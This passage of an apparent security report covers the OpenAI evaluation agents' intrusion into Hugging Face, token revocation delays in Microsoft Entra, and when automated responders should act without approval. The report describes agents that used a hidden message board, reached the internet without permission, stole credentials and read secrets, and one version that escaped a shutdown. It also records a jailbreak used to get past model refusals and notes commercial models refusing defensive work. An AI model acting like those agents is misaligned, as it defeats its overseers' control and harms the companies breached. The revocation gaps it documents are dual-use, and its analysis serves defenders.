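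The published findings also differ on what the agents reached. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets. According to Red Sky Alliance, a post-mortem published the same day with input from Hugging Face reported three partial datasets. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the AI analysis. OpenAI's later reconstruction offers some reassurance because it agrees on the main sequence of events, though the companies had shared findings by then.

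### Why commercial models refused the work

Hugging Face began its investigation by sending the log to leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hatagale says the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

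The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The model did the decoding described above. Running it in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the working credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. The disclosure doesn't say how much time the team lost by switching.

Refusals of this kind are hard to work around honestly, because an analyst can't ask what the attack commands did without including them. Jajodia and colleagues got past the same problem with GPT-5 only by using a jailbreak. Hatagale adds that attackers have plenty of time to find a way past a model's restrictions before they strike, whereas defenders run into those restrictions during an emergency.

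The AI companies also have a reasonable case for their safeguards. An explanation of how attack code works can help attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker can easily claim to be investigating an incident. OpenAI says it blocks dangerous security tasks in its commercial products before they reach the model. It tested these safeguards on the kind of evaluation behind this intrusion and found that they would have flagged the models' high-risk output as unsafe. OpenAI had turned the safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The intrusion is therefore also evidence for such safeguards, and Hugging Face says it is not arguing against them.

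However, restrictions on hosted models do little to stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model. Kaspersky argues that open-weight models are already good enough for real attacks with minimal human oversight. If so, a strict block hinders defenders more than it hinders attackers who have already switched to them.

The AI companies' main compromise is trusted-access programmes, in which they check who a security team is and what it does, then relax some restrictions for that team. This should help with routine work, but a team that applies during an intrusion may have to wait for approval. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention any such programme, and even with one, the company would still have needed to send stolen credentials to an outside company.

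Hugging Face advises that, before an incident happens, other defenders choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves. This seems right, but vetting has to include measuring how well the model does the job, since the performance of open-weight models differed widely in the ALERT-BENCH tests. Hugging Face had an advantage that many companies lack, since working with AI models is its business.

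### Which credentials Hugging Face replaced

By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials and tokens it knew were affected. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens. The disclosure includes no separate dates for these steps, and a revoked token can keep working for a while.

OpenAI reports that the agents took credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network, production database, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys for outside services. According to Kaspersky, one stored object contained 136 keys.

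On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many its staff found or whether the others still worked, so this confirms that Hugging Face had started replacing credentials but not that it had finished.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the measures that worked, including mass credential rotation, AI-assisted reconstruction, and replacing servers instead of repairing them. A co-author writing for SANS says the Hugging Face team reviewed the post-mortem. Because the company did all three in the same few days, nobody can say how much each contributed.

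AI seems to have played no direct part in these containment steps. Hugging Face credits it with detection and analysis, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that an AI system revoked a credential or isolated a server by itself. The case therefore shows AI supporting human responders, but not how well it would contain an intrusion on its own.

### How OpenAI found out

Weeks earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had noticed that an agent was using a shared software server as a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

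At Hugging Face, the software recognised an attack but did not page anyone. A faster page would have made no difference at OpenAI, because the people who received the alert investigated it, found the right cause and still underestimated it.

The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the following day.

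OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July at 12:03, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems.

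Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible through the request to revoke credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. By then, a week had passed since the agents' last recorded action. OpenAI brought in teams from across the company, which reported regularly to executives, and disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

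By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July, it found and stopped one more version that the company-wide shutdown had missed.

### What OpenAI changed

In June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

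The new time limits could have paused the evaluation before the agents read the 956 secrets on 19 July. With 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for a decision, the pause would have come by about 13:03, and the agents read the secrets at 14:43. The comparison is approximate because the limits apply to the new AI monitoring, while a conventional security tool raised the July alert.

OpenAI also says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, so earlier detection would have helped only if the people alerted had decided differently.

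OpenAI is therefore also changing its incident response process. The August report describes a new protocol that will define which model behaviour requires escalation, at what severity and to which teams. It will also set out who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart. When the report came out, OpenAI was still planning these changes and building tools to stop evaluations across the company.

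Outside scrutiny of these decisions is limited. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the models' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted their review to 7–13 July. The review therefore excluded the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue and the response after 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the published account of how OpenAI's staff handled those alerts comes from OpenAI.

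## How is access revoked, and how quickly does it take effect?

Disabling an account stops new sign-ins, but an intruder who is already signed in may keep some access for up to 90 minutes. In the main Microsoft 365 services, that access usually ends within five minutes. Mail rules, application permissions and the keys that programs use can last much longer, because someone has to find and remove each one separately.

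Suppose the company in the finance case uses Microsoft 365, so Microsoft Entra ID checks its sign-ins and issues its tokens. Other sign-in services work similarly, though their delays differ.

### What an intruder may still hold

When the thief signs in with a mail program, Entra issues an access token and a refresh token. The program presents the access token to the mail server with every request. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get another without asking for the password again. According to Microsoft, an access token lasts for a random time between 60 and 90 minutes by default. A refresh token usually lasts 90 days, and the program receives a new one each time it uses the old one.

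Revoking the refresh token prevents the next renewal, but an ordinary access token keeps working until it expires, because the mail server checks the expiry time and signature in the token itself without contacting Entra. If the SOC disables the account at a random moment in the token's life, the thief has about 38 minutes left on average and 90 at most. An automated intruder working as fast as OpenAI's agents did on their first day inside Hugging Face could take roughly 500 actions in 90 minutes.

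A password change may leave some of an employee's sessions active. If she changes her own password, Microsoft revokes the refresh tokens and cookies that came from a password sign-in, but not those from other methods, such as a security key. An administrator's reset in the Entra admin center also revokes the other refresh tokens, but leaves some cookies valid. The "Revoke sessions" command invalidates all the refresh tokens and cookies.

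In a browser, the thief holds two session cookies, one from Entra and one from the application he has opened. Entra cannot directly revoke the application's cookie, according to Microsoft's emergency instructions. The application has to end that session itself, and some applications never send the user back to Entra while their own session lasts. A company can configure Entra to notify applications of disabled accounts, but this synchronisation typically runs only every 20 to 40 minutes.

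An intruder may also have left behind other ways in:

- An API key is a fixed secret that a program presents instead of signing in. It works until it expires or someone revokes it at the service that issued it. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes a new option to revoke one type of credential at a time. Previously, the emergency command removed all of a user's credentials.
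- A newly registered device can help an intruder get new tokens. Disabling the device in Entra blocks this. Until August 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that disabling it also revoked the refresh tokens bound to it, but Entra Diff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation, shows that Microsoft has removed the statement. A SOC should therefore revoke the user's sessions as well.
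- A mail rule keeps forwarding messages after a password reset. CISA's *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends disabling the rule during the investigation and removing it afterwards.
- An application grant is a user's permission for an application to read her mail or files. Proofpoint, a security vendor, found that such access can survive both a password reset and a change of the second sign-in step. Someone has to revoke the grant or deactivate the application.

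### Continuous access evaluation

The obvious remedy is to make access tokens expire sooner, and a company can set their lifetime as low as 10 minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It now relies on continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies a service directly when it should stop accepting a user's tokens. With the thief's mail program, this works as follows:

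1. The program asks Entra for an access token and signals that it can handle an early refusal.
2. An administrator disables the account or revokes its refresh tokens, and Entra sends a notice to Exchange, the mail service.
3. The program presents its token. The token has not expired, but Exchange finds the notice and refuses the request.
4. The program returns to Entra for a new token. Entra demands a new sign-in, which fails because the account is disabled.

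Entra also sends such a notice when someone deletes the account, changes or resets its password, or turns on multifactor authentication for it, or when Entra's risk detection rates the user as high-risk. Removing the account from a privileged group is much slower and can take up to a day to reach the services, so Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions when such a change is urgent.

Microsoft warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. The German security company ERNW measured the delays in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Most revocations reached SharePoint and Teams within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Delays for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access Microsoft 365 data, ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW ran each test only three times, so longer delays may well occur.

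Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services for which ERNW obtained readable access tokens, only 33 (4.5%) supported CAE. That percentage understates the protection for ordinary office work, because the 33 include the services that hold most mail and documents. But ERNW found no support in Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, or in Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud servers. An intruder with administrator rights could do great damage in both. CAE also doesn't cover guest accounts, such as those of outside contractors.

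Even where a service supports CAE, Microsoft's own programs often request ordinary tokens. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) examined 30 days of sign-ins at Office 365 IT Pros' own small organisation and found CAE tokens for only three applications. It concludes that CAE covers much less of Microsoft 365 than many administrators probably assume. A SOC should filter its sign-in logs before an incident to see which tokens support CAE.

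Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects to revoke them early. A thief who triggers no notice and goes undetected can therefore use one stolen token for more than a day. ERNW saw the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services, and setting any sign-in frequency in Entra's access policies reduces it to 60 to 90 minutes.

CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) states that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token. This is true of ordinary tokens but out of date for services with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). A security operations center that doesn't know which kind of token the intruder holds should still plan for 90 minutes of continued access.

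### Shared signals between companies

The payment system in the finance case may come from another vendor, which also needs notice of the revocation. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, developed the Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. One company's system, the transmitter, sends short standard messages about security events to another's, the receiver. The two companies agree beforehand which events to share, about whom and by what route. SGNL (2025), an identity security company that helped write the specifications, welcomed their final versions in September 2025.

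The messages themselves follow the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), on which Microsoft based CAE. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event:

| Event type | What the message reports |
|---|---|
| Session revoked | A session has ended early |
| Session established | A new session has begun |
| Session presented | The sender has just seen a session in use |
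| Credential change | Someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a password, key or certificate |
| Token claims change | A fact recorded in a token, such as the user's role, is no longer the same |
| Assurance level change | The user has signed in by a stronger or weaker method |
| Device compliance change | A device has started or stopped meeting the company's rules |
| Risk level change | The sender now rates the risk as low, medium or high |

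An AI triage system could use the last type to flag a suspicious account within seconds. The specification requires the message to include the new risk level but only recommends giving a reason, so a receiver could lock someone out without knowing why the sender raised the risk level.

The specification defines the messages, but the receiver has to act on them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products and includes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance. Support is still uneven. ERNW found that Microsoft offers no public way for another company's service to receive its CAE notices directly, so the payment system would probably need its own revocation step.

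### The finance account, step by step

Microsoft publishes an ordered procedure for a hijacked mailbox. The table adapts it to the finance account by adding the payment system and moving the forwarding rule step earlier. The delays for Microsoft's services are those ERNW measured where CAE applies.

| Action | When it takes effect | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the account in Entra | New sign-ins: at once. SharePoint and Teams: mostly 10–40 seconds. Exchange: up to 5 minutes. Without CAE: up to 90 minutes | The employee loses her mail, files and other applications that use the account | Re-enable it (step 8) |
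| 2. Revoke all sessions | Refresh tokens: at once. Access tokens: as in step 1 | The employee has to sign in again on every device | Not needed; a new sign-in creates new tokens |
| 3. End the session in the payment system | At once if its administrator can do it by hand; otherwise the next synchronisation, typically every 20–40 minutes | Interrupts any payment work in progress | Restore access in the payment system |
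| 4. Turn off the forwarding rule | For mail that arrives afterwards | None, since the employee did not create it | Turn it on again |
| 5. Disable unknown devices and remove unknown sign-in methods | Blocks new tokens; existing access tokens as in step 1 | Microsoft's bulk command also disables the employee's own devices | Re-enable the devices; register the methods again |
| 6. Deactivate unknown applications | Blocks new tokens; existing ones run to their normal expiry | Stops the application for everyone who uses it | Reactivate it |
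| 7. Delete app passwords and API keys, and remove unexpected administrator roles | Depends on the service | Programs that rely on them stop working | Create new keys; assign the roles again |
| 8. Reset the password and re-enable the account | SharePoint and Teams: about 15 minutes. Exchange: 35–40 minutes | Programs that store the old password need the new one | Disable the account again |

Disabling the account comes first because a thief who is still signed in could replace a deleted rule with a new one. He might still do this in the minutes between the account being disabled and Exchange refusing his token, so the analyst should check the rules again afterwards. Step 7 is easy to forget because resetting the main password in Entra doesn't revoke app passwords, which some older programs use.

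These actions are mostly easy to reverse. According to Microsoft, disabling an account does not delete its mail or documents. But if the employee needs her mail to release the payments at 07:00, the SOC has to re-enable the account by about 06:20, or a colleague with the same authority has to release them.

An analyst may have to repeat some steps for the employee's other accounts, such as an administrator login. Microsoft's *MC1461704* (2026) announces a single workflow for disabling a person's linked accounts or revoking their sessions, with rollout planned from mid-October 2026. The workflow should save time, but it also makes it easier to lock someone out of all their accounts by mistake.

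### Service accounts and emergency administrators

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose one collects approved invoices each night and sends them to the bank. Disabling it stops the payments, but leaving it active may be worse. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that such an account may have permission to read every mailbox in the organisation.

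Fast revocation is also more limited for programs. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE covers only the requests they send to Microsoft Graph, and the program's developer has to opt in. It doesn't cover managed identities, a common type of service account whose credentials Azure handles. If the program that pays the invoices uses one, the SOC can't count on CAE to revoke its access quickly.

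Where CAE does work, it can interrupt a job halfway through. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the manual for a product that manages access rights, warns that long-running operations fail if someone disables the service account while they run. A half-finished payment run may be harder to repair than one that never started, because someone has to find out which payments the bank has already received.

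A gentler option is to deactivate the application behind the account. Microsoft's *RM545894* (2026) describes this as a reversible pause in which existing tokens keep working until they expire as normal. This could let a short payment run finish, but it could also let the intruder finish what they are doing. If the intruder has only copied the program's key, the SOC can issue a new key, switch the program to it and delete the old one, with a brief interruption.

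A publicly posted sample playbook, *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, excludes listed critical service accounts from automatic disabling unless specific override conditions apply. It also requires approval from tier 3 or management before disabling protected executives' accounts. This is sensible as long as someone is on call to decide about the excluded accounts, because otherwise no one will respond to an intruder in one of them until morning.

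Emergency administrator accounts are spare accounts for when the ordinary administrators can't sign in. They may be the only way to restore access if an automatic response locks out too many people, as happened in the 2025 Entra lockouts. Microsoft recommends protecting them with phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a physical security key, and monitoring every use. There is a strong case for exempting them from automatic disabling and paging a person whenever someone signs in to one. A company also needs at least two, so that if an intruder takes over one, the company can use the other to disable it.

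### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent may act through an employee's account or have its own identity, and revocation works differently in each case. If the agent uses the employee's account, disabling that account should also cut off the agent, with the usual delays. Microsoft describes an attack in which an intruder tricks a developer into giving up access to a GitHub account and then misuses the coding agent connected to it. Microsoft's security product, Defender, can respond by disabling the account and revoking its sessions.

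If the agent has its own identity, disabling the employee's account may leave it running. The SOC then has to know that the agent exists, who is responsible for it and which keys it holds. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents separate identities, and the company's *Monthly news* (2026) lists Defender support for them as a public preview in February. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also treat leaked agent credentials as an identity problem in *Securing non-human identities* and propose revoking them automatically.

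Revoking an agent's access leaves its program running, and the program may still hold keys to services outside the company. A SOC needs to stop the program as well as revoke its tokens, and check for other running versions, like the one that OpenAI's company-wide shutdown missed.

### What AI responders may revoke without approval

The clearest example of automatic revocation is an AI agent sold by Blackpoint Cyber, which provides security monitoring through IT service companies. The company's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes how the agent, which covers Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, suspends an account, forces a password reset and disrupts its active sessions without waiting for approval. A suspicious sign-in or inbox rule can trigger it, so the finance account would be a typical case. If the agent's confidence is below a set threshold, it passes the case and its reasoning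 to an analyst.

Blackpoint says its agent contains attacks in less than two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds, but it doesn't explain when it starts and stops timing. If timing stops when the agent sends its commands, the attacker may still be able to read mail for several minutes, given ERNW's results for Exchange. The company doesn't publish a rate of wrongful suspensions. It also describes its training data inconsistently. The post mentions millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches, while the press release from the same day, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), gives nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

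SentinelOne leaves more of the choice to its customers. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, security teams decide where its Purple AI system may act alone and where it must wait for approval. The system investigates an alert, then uses a language model to choose among response actions the team has built. SentinelOne says Purple AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but this figure doesn't show how often the system revokes access. The announcement doesn't list the kinds of access Purple AI may revoke, which presumably depend on the actions each customer provides.

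Microsoft builds automatic attack disruption into Defender. The feature combines signals from mail, accounts and devices, and uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. When it is confident enough, it can take these actions without approval, as Microsoft describes:

- Disable a user's account in Entra or in Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory for company networks.
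- "Contain" a user, which blocks the account on devices that Defender protects but leaves it active in Entra.
- Cut a computer off from the network, either by isolating the computer itself or by having protected devices refuse its traffic.

In the finance case, disabling the account is the only action that would help much, because the thief reads the mail from his own machine. Support for accounts at Amazon Web Services and at Okta, another sign-in provider, is still in preview.

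Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for these containment actions, measured on production data. It defines confidence as precision, so at most about one action in 100 should hit something harmless. To meet that standard when one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, a system that caught every attack could wrongly act on only about one harmless alert in 100,000. AIDA's false-alarm rate in the ALERT-BENCH test was more than 1,000 times as high. The comparison is loose because Microsoft judges whole incidents instead of single alerts, but it suggests that attack disruption acts only on the clearest cases. The 99% figure doesn't show how many attacks attack disruption leaves for analysts to find.

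## When should a system act before a person has looked?

A system should act first when the expected harm from waiting for a person is greater than the expected harm from locking out an innocent user. On the illustrative figures below, this justifies disabling an ordinary employee's account when the chance of an attack is at least 4%, but the account that pays suppliers only when it is at least about 89%. Attackers' speed strengthens the case for acting first, though less than the most commonly quoted figures suggest.

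### The cost threshold

Suppose an AI responder has investigated the finance alert and can either disable the account now or wait for an analyst. The choice depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the alert comes from a real attack.
- *L* is the extra loss if containment waits for a person.
- *C* is the cost of acting on an innocent user.

If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *L* is the harm from waiting during a real attack, and *C* is the needless harm from acting against an innocent user, then the expected harm is *pL* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*C* from acting at once. Acting at once is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

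*L* is smaller than the total damage from the attack, because it includes only the damage done after the system could have acted and before the analyst does. A lockout also disrupts the employee when the attack is real, but that disruption doesn't affect the comparison, since the analyst would have locked the account anyway.

Suppose wrongly locking out the finance employee costs $2,000 in lost work and late payments, and a thief does another $50,000 of damage while the alert waits for review. Locking the account is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 2,000/52,000, or about 4%, so the company can accept up to 25 wrong lockouts for each real attack it contains early.

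Mistakenly disabling the service account that sends approved invoices to the bank would hold up every payment the company owes. If *C* is therefore $400,000 and *L* is still $50,000, the threshold rises to 400,000/450,000, or about 89%, so automatic shutdown is justified only if there are at least eight real attacks for each wrong shutdown. With one attack in 1,000 alerts, about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be right, which is enough to justify automatic action on the employee's account but far too few for the service account.

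These dollar amounts are invented, and a real company's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Even then, the two accounts would need different treatment, because the employee's threshold is 17% with *L* as low as $10,000, and the service account's is 62% with *L* as high as $250,000.

A company can also change the threshold by changing how it works:

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Act at once above |
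|---|---|---|---|
| Finance employee, reviewed after an hour | $2,000 | $50,000 | 4% |
| Finance employee, reviewed within 5 minutes | $2,000 | $4,200 | 32% |
| Finance employee, locked out at 02:00 and restored before work | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Payments service account, disabled | $400,000 | $50,000 | 89% |
| Payments service account, new payments held for 15 minutes | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% |

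Faster review lowers *L*. The five-minute figure assumes the damage builds up evenly over the hour. Easy reversal lowers *C*, which is why a short hold on payments needs much weaker evidence than a shutdown. If the hold prevents only half the loss, though, its threshold is 44%.

### How much an attacker does while the alert waits

Several security companies published attack timings in 2026, but they measured different intervals. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and ReliaQuest (2026) give breakout time, which runs from an attacker's first access to the first move to another system. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time until data leaves the company. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives that too, as well as the time until the attacker first tries to reach Active Directory, which controls accounts on many company networks. Kutscher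 (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, uses investigations by Google's Mandiant to report how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another.

| Source | Cases | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Criminal intrusions in 2025 | First access to second system | Average 29 minutes, down from 98 in 2021; fastest 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | Incidents in 2025 | First access to second system | Average 34 minutes, down from 48 in 2024; fastest 4 minutes |
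| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 major incidents | First access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Start of attack to Active Directory attempt, and to data theft | Median 3.4 hours, and about 79 hours |
| Kutscher | Mandiant investigations in 2025 | First access to hand-over | Median 22 seconds, down from more than 8 hours in 2022 |

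The 22-second figure is the least useful of these for setting *L*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-overs appeared in only 9% of the investigations, and that the first group now commonly installs malware directly for the second. The figure mostly reflects that change in method and doesn't measure how soon the damage begins. Across all of Mandiant's cases, attackers were inside for a median of 14 days before being detected.

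The 72-minute and 79-hour figures also differ because they cover different sets of intrusions. *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) specifies that the 72 minutes applies to the fastest quarter of intrusions, which took 285 minutes a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks works with large organisations whose SOC had already "called for backup", so its data excludes attacks that a SOC stopped by itself. Of Sophos's cases, 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos also sells response services and has no obvious reason to make attackers look slow, so I would not dismiss its figure as an outlier.

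Breakout time is the wrong measure for a stolen mailbox, because the thief already has what he came for. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, without moving to another system. But the theft itself can take much longer. In an intrusion at a US law firm that CrowdStrike timed, the attacker started using Google Drive to take data out after four minutes and was still doing so more than 80 minutes later. An analyst who approved containment after 20 minutes would have been late but could still have prevented much of the loss.

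Automatic action therefore helps most against attacks that are too fast for an analyst but not for the software. Disabling an account would often achieve little against the 27-second breakout, because the change can take up to five minutes to reach Exchange. A 20-minute wait usually does little harm when the attacker takes three days. Late detection can matter more than either delay. In Sophos's data, theft typically happened about two hours before the attack was detected, so skipping the approval step would not have saved the stolen data, though it might have stopped the ransomware that can follow.

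A company could also sensibly let a system disable employees' accounts more readily at night. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours, and that 37% of 321 attacks with a known start time began between 23:00 and 03:00. Few analysts are on duty then, which raises *L*, and most employees are asleep, which lowers *C*. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the service account, because it does its work at night.

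### Whether the system's confidence is right

The rule depends on the true probability of an attack, but an AI responder can supply only its own estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the alerts it rates 90% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks.

A model can be calibrated on a benchmark and badly overconfident in a SOC, where attacks are much rarer. If the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on the main ALERT-BENCH sample, they would be right only about 4% of the time on similar alerts with one attack in 1,000. That is roughly the threshold for locking out the finance employee, so a lockout that looked clearly justified becomes a close decision.

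Overconfidence is most harmful when the threshold for acting is high. If the system reports 95% confidence for the service account and the true probability is 60%, shutting the account down costs $130,000 more on average than waiting. The same error about the employee's account wouldn't change the decision, since 60% is still far above the 4% threshold.

Aaron Bugal, a field security chief at Sophos, told PCQuest, an Indian technology magazine, that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. That period should produce enough cases to expose a badly calibrated system for ordinary accounts, but probably not for critical ones. A system that is right only 86% of the time, which is below the service account's threshold, would still get twenty shutdowns in a row right about one time in twenty. An average can also hide weak cases, because a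 system that is right 99% of the time overall may still act on a few alerts where the odds are even.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors how their AI communicates low confidence and how it behaves in those cases. It also wants quantified evidence from operational use. Given the arithmetic above, a buyer should also ask what share of alerts were attacks in the setting where the vendor measured the system's accuracy.

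### Whose cost counts, and how often

The $2,000 estimate for the finance employee is valid only if the system makes one mistake at a time. If a faulty update locks out 200 people at once, multiplying that estimate by 200 gives $400,000, and the true cost is probably higher because the colleague who could have released the payments is locked out too. Limiting how many accounts the system may disable in an hour keeps *C* closer to the original estimate.

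*C* also falls mainly on people outside the SOC. The finance department loses the morning's work and suppliers wait for their money, while the SOC gets the blame if a thief succeeds. A SOC that counted only a tenth of *C* would disable the employee's account at 0.4% instead of 4%, and the service account at 44% instead of 89%. Even a careful SOC could make this mistake, because its logs don't show when payments are due. The system owner should therefore estimate *C* before any alert arrives.

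### Dismissal has a threshold too

When a system closes an alert, it also acts before a person has looked. Let *R* be the cost of having an analyst review the alert and *M* the total loss if nobody notices the attack. *M* is usually much larger than *L*, because no analyst is about to step in. If the analyst would recognise the attack, closing the alert unread makes sense only when *pM* < *R*, or *p* < *R*/*M*.

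If a review costs $20 and a missed compromise costs $200,000, an alert is worth reviewing when the probability of compromise is at least one in 10,000, or 0.01%. For the finance employee, the system should close alerts below 0.01%, send those between 0.01% and 4% to an analyst, and act before an analyst has looked on anything above 4%. For the service account, it should send alerts between 0.01% and 89% to an analyst.

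A system may close alerts without review only if it is accurate enough. At AIDA's test rates, and with one attack in 1,000 alerts, the expected loss from each closed alert is about $6, less than the $20 cost of a review. For a system that misses 40% of attacks, the expected loss is about $80, so a person should read the alerts it would close. *R* is higher for a SOC with a full queue, because each review displaces another.

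Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second, more serious intrusion. Under the rule, a low-impact alert can have a high *M* because of the intrusion that follows it.

Automatic dismissal is already common. Bugal says that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service. Practitioners seem to argue about this much less than about automatic lockouts, although on these figures a wrong dismissal costs 100 times as much as wrongly locking out an employee. One likely reason is that employees complain when they are locked out.

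### The dispute over waiting for approval

People who want systems to act alone argue mainly that speed matters. ReliaQuest reports that containment takes four minutes on average with AI and automation and 16 hours without, and describes a race that manual response "cannot win". *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) recommends that ReliaQuest's customers use automated playbooks to disable users or isolate computers as soon as a high-confidence threat appears. Sivesind concludes that security teams must authorise AI agents to take narrow containment actions without waiting for a person. He quotes Sean Malone, security chief at the vendor BeyondTrust, as saying that the fastest intrusions leave no time for handoffs or ticket queues.

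Comparing four minutes with 16 hours overstates the case against requiring approval. ReliaQuest sells the automation, and its announcement gives the 16 hours both as an average and as an upper limit. More importantly, a manual response can include hours in which nobody has opened the alert. If an AI system has already investigated and an analyst on duty only has to approve the action, removing the approval step might save five or ten minutes. None of the timings above shows how many incidents companies fail to contain because of those minutes.

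The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advise limiting AI agents to low-risk tasks. In July, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and widening an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. In its May guidance, the agency foresaw AI running several response playbooks at once at machine speed, with people overseeing high-impact decisions and reviewing proposed actions in uncertain cases.

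The vendors' and agencies' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Vendors ask for high confidence, which is a condition on *p*, and the agencies ask for low impact and reversibility, which are conditions on *C*. Disabling an employee's account on strong evidence can satisfy both. Bugal takes a similar middle position, in which a system could take reversible precautions before the investigation ends, such as preventing a user from opening more sessions, but a person must be able to interrupt anything that could affect essential systems.

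They do conflict when both *C* and *L* are high. Suppose an intruder in the payments service account could steal $5 million before an analyst responds. The threshold falls from 89% to about 7%, but under the agencies' advice a person would still have to approve the shutdown because its impact is high. Taken literally, that advice leaves out the loss from waiting. It is still a reasonable default where a company can't check the system's confidence, and the company can lower *L* by paying someone to be on call. I think the case for acting first is stronger for ordinary employees' accounts, where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to measure.

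Part of this disagreement is about facts that SOCs could measure. They could record when the AI reached its verdict, when a person approved the action and what the attacker did in between. They could also count how often high-confidence verdicts were wrong and record the harm each wrong lockout caused.

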